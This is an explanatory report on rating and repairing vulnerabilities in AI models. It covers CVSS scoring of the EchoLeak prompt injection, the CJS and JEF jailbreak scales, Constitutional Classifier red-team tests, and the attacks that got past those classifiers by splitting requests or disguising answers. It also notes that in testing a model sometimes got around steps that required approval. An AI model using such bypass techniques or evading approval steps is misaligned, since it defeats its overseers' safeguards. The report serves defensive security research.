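Each answer stands for a number. The four answers about ease are multiplied together and by 8.22 to give an ease score of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. The losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability combine as 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A), where high counts as 0.56, low as 0.22 and none as 0. The NVD's answers give 0.56. With unchanged scope, the formula multiplies this by 6.42 to get an impact of 3.6, and adding the ease score gives 7.5. Microsoft's answers give 1 − 0.44 × 0.78, or about 0.66. With changed scope, a different formula gives an impact of 4.7 and multiplies the sum of ease and impact by 1.08, so the score is 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7), or 9.3.

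If Microsoft had rated the loss of integrity as none, its score would have been 8.6. More than half of the gap between the two scores therefore comes from the scope rating. Scope is hard to rate for an assistant designed to read other programs' data, because a scorer could treat the user's mailbox as part of Copilot or as a separate system.

### What a CVE number does for a hosted model

Microsoft assigned EchoLeak's CVE number itself, as the CVE programme allows approved vendors to do. The record lists no version number and has the tag "exclusively hosted service", which means the vulnerability exists only in a service the vendor runs. Customers had nothing to install, so for them the CVE number was mainly a shared name for the problem and public confirmation that it had existed.

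The record uses conventional software categories. It classifies EchoLeak as CWE-74, the code for injection in general, while *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists the narrower CWE-77, for command injection.

Tools that depend on CVE numbers can also give misleading results when the software runs only on a vendor's servers. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. In November 2026 it gave EchoLeak a score of about 7%, higher than the scores of 94% of vulnerabilities, although Microsoft had fixed the only copy of the affected software 18 months earlier.

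The CVE programme can handle an AI flaw that lets an attacker cross a security boundary in a named product. A jailbreak that only produces a harmful answer fits the programme less well, and would probably not qualify for a CVE number under OpenAI's rules.

CVSS has the same limitation. Suppose a jailbreak makes a model write ransomware. The developer loses no data, nobody alters its files and the service keeps running. A scorer would rate all three losses "none", giving a score of 0 however good the ransomware is. The scorer could count the harm to the ransomware's future victims, but would have to guess who they are and how well they protect themselves. CVSS also doesn't account for how many forbidden tasks a technique unblocks, or whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

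CVSS can give even conventional threats the same severity when they differ in important ways. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, notes that a malicious insider gets the same severity whether a company runs the model itself or uses someone else's servers. *SkillVetBench* (2026) scored flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions that people add to AI agents. Data-exposure flaws averaged only 1.84 under CVSS 4.0, but a language model acting as judge flagged those skills as suspicious because their instructions could lead an agent to send data out. The judge may be wrong, but CVSS was not designed to assess threats that arise when a model follows written instructions.

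### The four axes of the CJS scale

Anthropic designed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for this gap and published it in July 2026 as an early draft. It had been working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools or weaker models do as well | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
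| Breadth | How many different targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the known technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

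Capability gain is how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking skill, whereas ease of weaponization depends on the prompting skill needed to use it. A jailbreak that only an experienced prompter can reproduce may still give expert-level help with an attack. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a model produces 50 supposed exploits and only an expert can tell which two work, the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

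The scorer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding points makes sense on such a scale because the points work like logarithms, and adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could still get points for being public and easy to use, so Anthropic stops the scoring if capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

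The calculated level is a minimum. The scorer may raise it if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix or contain the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another unfixed finding.

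The first of these corrects a weakness in adding the scores. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes might have exposed a flaw in millions of computers, yet it has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four.

### Two jailbreaks scored

Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the logging software Log4j. Researchers discovered Log4Shell in November 2021, when it affected about a tenth of all digital assets, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*. In December 2021, assuming that no other tool could find the flaw, this would have been a large capability gain and a severe jailbreak. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing.

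Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10. The two scores don't conflict, because CVSS rates the damage the vulnerability can do to a system, while CJS rates what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities.

Suppose a researcher spends three months finding a way to make a hosted model write working exploits for several kinds of web-application flaw. The technique doesn't work for malware or other tasks. A skilled prompter needs about 30 tries, but the result saves an expert a day's work. The researcher tells only the developer. Two months later, someone else posts the technique online with a program that automates the retries. A year later, a free model can write the same exploits without a jailbreak.

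| Axis | When reported | After the post | After the free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High | 0 |
| Breadth | Middling | Middling | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | High | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | Highest | Not scored |
| Result | A moderate total | A much higher total | CJS-0 |

The hosted model has not changed at any point. The developer could raise the first rating if it expected a fix to take six months, but it could not lower the second rating on the grounds that its monitoring would probably catch attackers.

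In its published examples, Anthropic also rates a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026). It rates a database attack found in common tutorials as CJS-0.

### A baseline that moves

A jailbreak's capability gain falls as other models improve. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, similarly says that today's advanced capability may become commonplace defensive practice later. This change can be fast. GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits in five months, so a jailbreak that unlocked only that level of ability would have lost much of its CJS score.

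This is reasonable up to a point. Fixing a jailbreak does little good if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, and the stricter safeguard may block defenders. But a public tool can still be hard to use. Someone who can't afford the hardware to run a large open-weight model gains something from a jailbroken hosted one.

The baseline can also become circular. Suppose one jailbreak works on five companies' models. If each company counts the other four jailbroken models as existing tools, all five can record a capability gain of zero, even though attackers would have had none of this help without the jailbreak. The scale would avoid this if scorers compared each model only with tools that don't depend on that jailbreak.

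The main dispute over Amazon's report was also about capability gain. On the new scale, Anthropic's account would imply a score of CJS-0, while the officials' account would imply a high score. Two weeks after the shutdown, the think tank CNAS (2026) still described the severity as contested. A shared scale would have made clear what the two sides disagreed about, but it would not have settled which side was right.

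### Who does the grading

Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how to respond to jailbreaks of its own models, and a low score saves it work and embarrassment. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, objects that a scale owned by the companies under evaluation will lack credibility. It prefers an independent owner such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The newsletter's author is a founding member of an OWASP scoring project, so also has an interest in who owns the scale.

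Gleave, who leads the safety non-profit FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that AI companies listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how serious the vulnerabilities are and decide on their own when to fix them. FAR.AI tests many leading models before release, so less established researchers probably have even less influence.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a higher score than the NVD did, which shows that a vendor does not always play down its own flaws. Because the answers behind both scores were published, anyone can see that the two disagreed about scope and integrity, and can decide which was right. The ban on lowering a CJS level protects less than it seems to, because a developer that wants a low rating can choose low scores on the four axes. Outsiders could catch this if developers published the four scores with the evidence for each, particularly the results from other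 models.

### How secrecy lowers the score

A jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the highest score if someone posts it publicly. A researcher who follows the rules and waits may therefore get a slower fix than one who publishes, or a smaller payment where rewards depend on severity. This could weaken coordinated disclosure, which depends on researchers' willingness to wait.

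The lower score reflects a real difference in immediate danger. But one person's silence is weak protection when others can find the same thing, as happened with OpenAI's hidden sizes and ChatGPT's leaked training data. CVSS handles this with two scores. EchoLeak's 9.3 excludes whether attackers have a working exploit or the vendor has a fix. Microsoft recorded those facts separately, and they lower the score to 8.1. CJS could likewise have one level for what the jailbreak makes possible and another for how urgent it is today. Developers could then base rewards on the first.

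### Context and other kinds of harm

Resilient Cyber also thinks the CJS scale needs to account for where a model is used. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do much less damage than a jailbroken agent with control of a company's live systems, even if the same technique was used on both. A developer can't know every customer's set-up, so each customer would have to adjust the rating. The newsletter predicts that most won't, because most never did so with CVSS. It cites research finding that choosing which vulnerabilities to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random.

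For this reason, American officials have moved away from CVSS. According to Resilient Cyber, a directive from the cybersecurity agency CISA replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with SSVC, a method that leads to a decision instead of a number. CISA recorded that nobody was known to be exploiting EchoLeak, that attackers could automate it and that it could give them total control. Anthropic accepts that any scoring method will be imperfect, but argues that even an approximate rating helps companies and governments talk to each other.

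CJS covers only cyberattacks, so it assigns no level to a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a biological weapon or produces child abuse material. The capability-gain question would work for biology, but the answer is harder to test, because testers can run an exploit on a spare computer but should not make a pathogen to check whether a recipe works.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers more kinds of harm. FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. This cost is easier to compare across companies than a judgement about severity. But it measures a model's defences, so a developer can't use it to decide which of two reported jailbreaks to fix first.

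### Other scales, and two meanings of "universal"

Mozilla's 0DIN bounty programme has its own 0 to 10 score for jailbreaks, called JEF. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of vendors affected, and BM is the share of models affected. RT is the share of test subjects on which the technique works, and FD measures how fully the answers provide what the attacker wanted. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average FD of 80%, which gives it a score of 6.95.

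JEF and CJS reward different kinds of breadth. Suppose two jailbreaks both produce perfect answers. The first works on all three subjects but only one of the ten models, and its JEF score is 6.65. The second works on every model from every vendor but on only one subject. Its RT is 0, because 0DIN gives no credit for transfer to a technique that works on only one subject, but its JEF score is higher, at 7.0. Under CJS, the jailbreak that works on more tasks would normally score higher for breadth, and the number of vendors would not count.

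This difference also affects what "universal" means. By calling Amazon's finding "non-universal", Anthropic meant that the technique unblocked only a narrow set of behaviours in Fable 5. The researchers who proposed a disclosure centre for "universally transferable" flaws meant flaws that many companies' models share. A jailbreak can be universal in one sense but not the other. Bounties make the first sense more precise by requiring a technique to work on a fixed set of questions. Whether a jailbreak counts as universal then depends partly on how many questions the company picks and how hard they are.

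Academic researchers often grade only the model's answer. *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) scores answers from 1 (borderline) to 5 (extremely harmful). This method works for any subject, but two techniques that produce the same answer get the same score, even if one takes a minute and the other takes a month.

The OWASP project, AIVSS, covers jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities, such as data poisoning and agents that act against their users' aims. It was at version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber described it. Its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the NSA. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed another CVSS-style system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria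 closely resemble three of the four CJS axes.

It is easier to find support for these scales than examples of their use. A jailbreak must score at least 70% on 0DIN's tests to qualify for its bounty, and Anthropic has said how CJS levels would guide its response. Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped draft CJS, but that does not commit them to using it to rate jailbreaks of their own models.

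## How vulnerabilities in models are fixed

In ordinary software, a vulnerability often comes from a mistake in a few lines of code, such as a missing check on which files a user may open. A programmer can add the check and test whether it works. Most flaws in a model can't be traced to particular lines of code, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of weights working together. The abilities behind a forbidden answer are also mostly ones the developer wants to keep. For example, the knowledge of chemistry a model needs to help a student with homework could also help someone make a poison.

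The software around a model can contain ordinary bugs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a test of a new safeguard at Anthropic in which one report looked like a universal jailbreak. The cause was a programming error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the safeguard had flagged an answer. Engineers can correct an error like that directly, but for most jailbreaks and prompt injections they have to change the model's training or the system around it.

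Developers seldom publish how long repairs take, so the times in this table are rough estimates.

| Repair | Time to deploy | What it stops | Variants of the attack | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Requests similar to the new training examples | Some | Can change unrelated answers |
| Add or retrain a classifier | Days to weeks | Requests and answers on forbidden subjects | Many, if the training examples vary enough | Blocks harmless requests, uses computing power |
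| Change the system prompt | Hours or days | A bad habit in one product | Few | Leaves other products unprotected |
| Remove an interface feature | Weeks or months | Attacks that need the feature | All that need it | Breaks customers' programs and some research |
| Limit what an agent may do | Days to weeks | The damage a hijacked agent can do | Most | Makes the agent less useful |
| Monitor use and close accounts | Hours after detection | Continued misuse from known accounts | Those the monitor recognises | Requires stored data, catches some honest users |

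### Changing the model, its prompt or its interface

To retrain a model against an attack, the developer adds examples of the attack to the training data, each paired with a refusal, and adjusts the weights until the model refuses. The change protects every product that uses the new version. It can also alter answers unrelated to the attack, so the developer has to repeat its other tests before release.

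Safety training alone did little against the testers in Sharma and colleagues' study. On a sample of the testers' prompts, a version of Claude without safety training gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time, and a version with it about 14%. A classifier that checked requests cut the rate to 2%, and a second one that checked answers cut it to 0.5%. The testers had often reworded dangerous questions to look innocent. This rewording probably explains why even the version without safety training gave so few harmful answers, and it left little room for safety training to show an effect.

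A developer can also alter the model only for certain requests. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's list of methods for the hidden limits on AI development in Fable 5: rewriting the prompt, adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations, and fine-tuning a small set of weights. These changes don't affect other users' answers, but testers can't see them.

Editing the system prompt is quicker, since it only means changing text. Anthropic largely dealt with Fable 5's worse handling of conversations about self-harm this way. But the model reads the system prompt in the same stream as the rest of its input, so a jailbreak that overrides the old instructions may override the new ones too. The change also doesn't apply to customers who use the model through the API.

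Removing a feature from the interface blocks attacks that depend on it, whatever the attacker writes. OpenAI and Google did this after Carlini and colleagues used API features to steal part of a model. When Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, new API accounts lost the ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. People had been using this feature to extract the reasoning and copy the model's abilities. Anthropic let existing accounts keep the feature until its next models, to avoid disrupting customers whose programs depend on it, so anyone with an older account could still use the technique on Fable 5.1.

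### Limiting agents and watching accounts

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a model can't reliably tell a stranger's instructions from its user's, but developers can limit the harm. A data theft like EchoLeak requires an assistant that can both read private files and send data out. If the assistant can do only one of these, it can't leak the files even if it follows hidden instructions. Limiting what an assistant can do on its own also protects against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but an assistant that has to ask before sending every email saves its user less work.

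The software around the model has to enforce such limits, since a model might not follow them. In Anthropic's tests before the release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model sometimes got around steps that required approval.

Monitoring catches misuse after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, the system prompts Claude to assess the conversation and give the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while flagging 1% of harmless ones. The 78% measures agreement with the other classifier, so it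 doesn't account for misuse that both missed. A prompt that misleads the model might also mislead its assessment. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that the method uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

A false alarm in monitoring takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the user, so a monitor can be more sensitive than a blocking classifier. But monitoring doesn't stop the first harmful answer from reaching the attacker. Closing the account then stops the attacker only until they open another, and Anthropic says that people who copy its models on an industrial scale use thousands of fake accounts.

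Monitoring also requires the developer to keep users' conversations for a while. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic says it stores them for 30 days to catch new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to reduce false positives. For businesses that object, Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud servers. The customer's staff do any human review by default under this system.

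### How written rules become a classifier

Anthropic bases its classifiers on what it calls a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Without rules about what to allow, a classifier tends to block anything that mentions the subject.

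Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into training data in several steps:

1. A language model without safety training wrote requests covering every category in the constitution, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. Software multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
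4. A model that had read descriptions of known jailbreaks invented further attacks.
5. The team added harmless requests, which contractors had collected.

They trained two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after every token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer. It can't withdraw words the user has already seen, so the classifier has to detect a harmful answer early.

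When a new kind of attack or danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. This is faster than retraining the model itself, which stays the same.

### Setting the threshold

A low threshold catches more attacks and blocks more harmless requests. Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests and 100 attacks a day, and its developer can choose among three settings:

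| Setting | Attacks stopped | False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocks per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 14 |
| Middle | 95 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 105 |
| Strict | 99 | 1% | 100,000 | 1,010 |

At the middle setting, the classifier correctly allows 99.9% of harmless requests, but fewer than one in 100 of the requests it blocks is an attack. Moving to the strict setting stops four more attacks and blocks another 90,000 harmless requests, or 22,500 for each extra attack stopped. That may be justified to deny someone help with a biological weapon, but it would be absurd for a jailbreak that only gets the model to find bugs that any scanner can find.

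Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives. They then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On real conversations with several turns, for instance, false positives could rise by at most half a percentage point. That limit was an average over all users, and the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

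Anthropic sets the boundary for blocking requests well short of the behaviour it is worried about, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Because of this "safety margin", a small jailbreak that shifts the boundary slightly gives the attacker access only to tasks that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, as small in this sense. A more serious jailbreak crosses the margin and unblocks harmful tasks.

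This means that a successful jailbreak isn't always evidence of danger, but a developer could dismiss any report by saying so. Outsiders can check that claim only if they know where the margin ends. Anthropic has published categories of cybersecurity requests, but these help only partly because it allows some low-risk requests and blocks others.

The margin frustrated security workers when Fable 5 launched. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that the model refused even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Another security veteran, Matt Suiche, found that asking for secure code set off the safeguards.

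thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's warning that making its hidden limits visible would also mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

### How the classifiers held up

Anthropic first tested a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for one technique that would get answers to ten dangerous questions. Sharma and colleagues put the time participants spent at more than 3,000 hours, with a best estimate of 4,720. None of the 113 reports described a technique that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a usable product.

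An improved version, with rules about chemical weapons, was much less disruptive. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant.

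In February 2025, Anthropic opened a model guarded by classifiers to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could check with an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them and investigated people who kept triggering them.

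The next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the request. For example, an answer about food flavourings looks harmless unless the classifier can also see that the user has made "food flavourings" a code name for something else. This design cost 50% more to run than the old one, so the team added a cheap first stage.

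The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. It needs little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score is high, the exchange goes to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In a month of trials, the probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to this second stage. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because a high score leads to another check rather than a refusal.

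| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier (final) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In about 1,736 hours of work on the final system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No tester found a technique that got the model to answer all eight questions.

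The final design is clearly cheaper than the old one, adding only about 1% to the cost of running a model, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The gain in protection is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to turn up about four vulnerabilities, but would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

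Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but most of that drop came from something other than the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the old design again with newer rules, its refusal rate was only 0.073%.

According to a footnote in the paper, nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. When a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, the result shows only what its participants could do for the reward offered, and a government or a criminal group may have more time and money.

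### The Fable 5 repairs

The classifier that Anthropic added in June 2026 blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. The company's announcement doesn't state how often the classifier blocks rewordings of the technique, or how much more often it flags harmless coding and debugging requests. Without these two numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the added protection justifies the harmless requests it wrongly flags. The case for the classifier looks weak, since by Anthropic's own account much less capable models could do the work it blocks.

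Anthropic started with very strict biology safeguards and loosened them later. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could give significant help to someone making a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported user complaints that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

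Anthropic consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier for the looser rules it announced in August. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Fable 5 could now help people understand lab results and symptoms, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research. Better classification can't fully solve this, because the same work may serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

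Fable 5.1 brought a similar change for cybersecurity. Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of the reduction came from a new rule that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Such a rule change reduces blocks without making the classifier more accurate. Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessor. Fable 5.1's safeguards still triggered more often than those of Opus 5.

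Published test scores give some idea of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.1, scored 55.8%. In Fable 5.1's test, a weaker model completed the cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards blocked.

### Whether a repair covers the next attack

If a developer blocks only the exact prompt in a report, an attacker can change a few words and try again. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested whether one successful jailbreak per strategy was enough to build a broader defence. A language model made up to 1,000 attempts at variations on each jailbreak, and the developer trained the defence on the results. The experiment then measured how well the defence blocked further examples of the same strategies and unfamiliar variants. The defence worked better when it was trained on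 more variations and when a more capable model generated them. A report with a single working example can therefore be enough to start a broader fix.

Sharma and colleagues found similar benefits from varied training data. They held out 5,681 jailbreak attempts for testing, which used techniques missing from the training examples, some of them entirely new. The guarded model refused over 95% of these, compared with 14% for the unguarded one. Larger classifiers and more varied training examples generally improved the results.

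These attempts existed before the test, however, and real attackers can study a defence to find what it misses. Cunningham and colleagues report that further tests of the first Constitutional Classifiers revealed two such weaknesses. Some attacks split a request into pieces that looked harmless separately. Others disguised the answer so that a classifier checking only the answer would not recognise it. Both exploited the separate checking of requests and answers, a design Anthropic had described to its first testers and then published.

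Disguising a request has a drawback for the attacker too, because it makes the model less accurate. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one of these attacks and 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, since it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less. They responded with the exchange classifier, and attackers will presumably look for its weaknesses. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and aims to find the worst ones before attackers do.

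### Closed and open models

Someone who reports a software bug can often suggest a patch, and can install the vendor's patch to check it. Someone who reports a flaw in a closed model can do neither. They can resend the prompts from the report, but if the model refuses, they don't know whether the developer retrained it, adjusted a classifier or blocked a few phrases. They also can't measure how many harmless requests the repair blocks, because only the developer sees all the traffic. However, the developer can protect every user at once, and can withdraw a bad repair just as quickly.

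Anyone with the skill and hardware can repair an open-weight model by fine-tuning it or putting a classifier in front of it on their own servers, and they can publish the improved weights. A hospital that runs such a model doesn't have to wait for the developer. But nobody can recall the copies already in circulation, so an attacker can keep the unrepaired version, or download the new one and remove the repair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people can remove safety code or undo the safety training, and that nobody oversees how they use the model afterward.

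*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models misses the real problem, because fine-tuning can remove the safeguards of closed models too. The comparison is only partly fair, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect its customers' training data or shut down the service, and a developer can't do either once it has published its model's weights.

Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive changes to the weights, with limited success so far. One approach, unlearning, trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such methods have tended to hide the knowledge without removing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites tests in which the strongest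 tamper-resistant methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that defences designed against fine-tuning can also fail against simpler attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start works better than adding safeguards later. The *Singapore Consensus* also cites an experiment in which developers filtered text about biological hazards out of the pre-training data. The resulting model was over ten times more resistant to learning the material through fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after pre-training. Filtering is harder to apply to cybersecurity, because a model that can fix bugs needs much of the knowledge that an attacker wants. It also can't repair a model that is already public, since it requires training a new one.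 Another proposal is to encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with an authorised key, but nobody has demonstrated this on the largest models.

The developer of an open-weight model therefore needs to find serious flaws before release, including those that appear only after someone tampers with the weights. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before publishing the weights.

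## Which rules of software disclosure hold for AI models

Coordinated disclosure gives a vendor time to repair a vulnerability before the public learns of it. This works well for a bug on a chatbot's login page but badly for a jailbreak of an open-weight model, because the developer can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Most vulnerabilities in AI models fall between these two cases.

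The practice rests on five assumptions:

- The flaw is distinct, so people can agree on what it is and when it is gone.
- One vendor owns it.
- A fix exists.
- Users receive the fix.
- Publication helps defenders more than attackers.

Software doesn't always meet these conditions either. A flaw in a widely used component may affect hundreds of companies, and many people never install patches.

### Distinct flaws with one owner

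Some flaws in AI products meet every condition. CAISI, the US testing centre, found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user. Under some circumstances, they let an attacker control the agent during a session and impersonate the user, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The attack combined conventional software flaws with hijacking of the agent, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Once such a fix is live, details of the flaw are of little use to attackers because nobody can run the old version.

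Jailbreaks are harder to separate into distinct flaws than software bugs are. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) attributes jailbreaks to the way models learn. A model uses examples to approximate the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. Better examples make the boundary more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly, so every model will treat some harmful requests as ones to answer. A jailbreak report identifies a few of these requests but can't show how many others exist. If two researchers submit differently worded prompts, the developer may not know whether they have found one flaw or two.

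People can still name and track a technique. CERT/CC gave separate entries to the two jailbreaks in its April 2025 notice. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports how many jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on successive Claude models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, whose suspension cut the testing short. These counts help compare models, but they depend on how 0DIN groups similar prompts.

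It can also be unclear whether a flaw exists. DeepSeek told CERT/CC that the "system prompt" and "internal parameters" in one example were hallucinations, not leaked information. Outsiders could not check this without seeing the real system prompt.

The assumption of a single owner fails for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". When software companies share a vulnerability, the flaw is often in a component they all use, so the component's maker can write one patch for everyone. Developers whose models share a jailbreak usually have no common component to patch, so each has to make its own repair.

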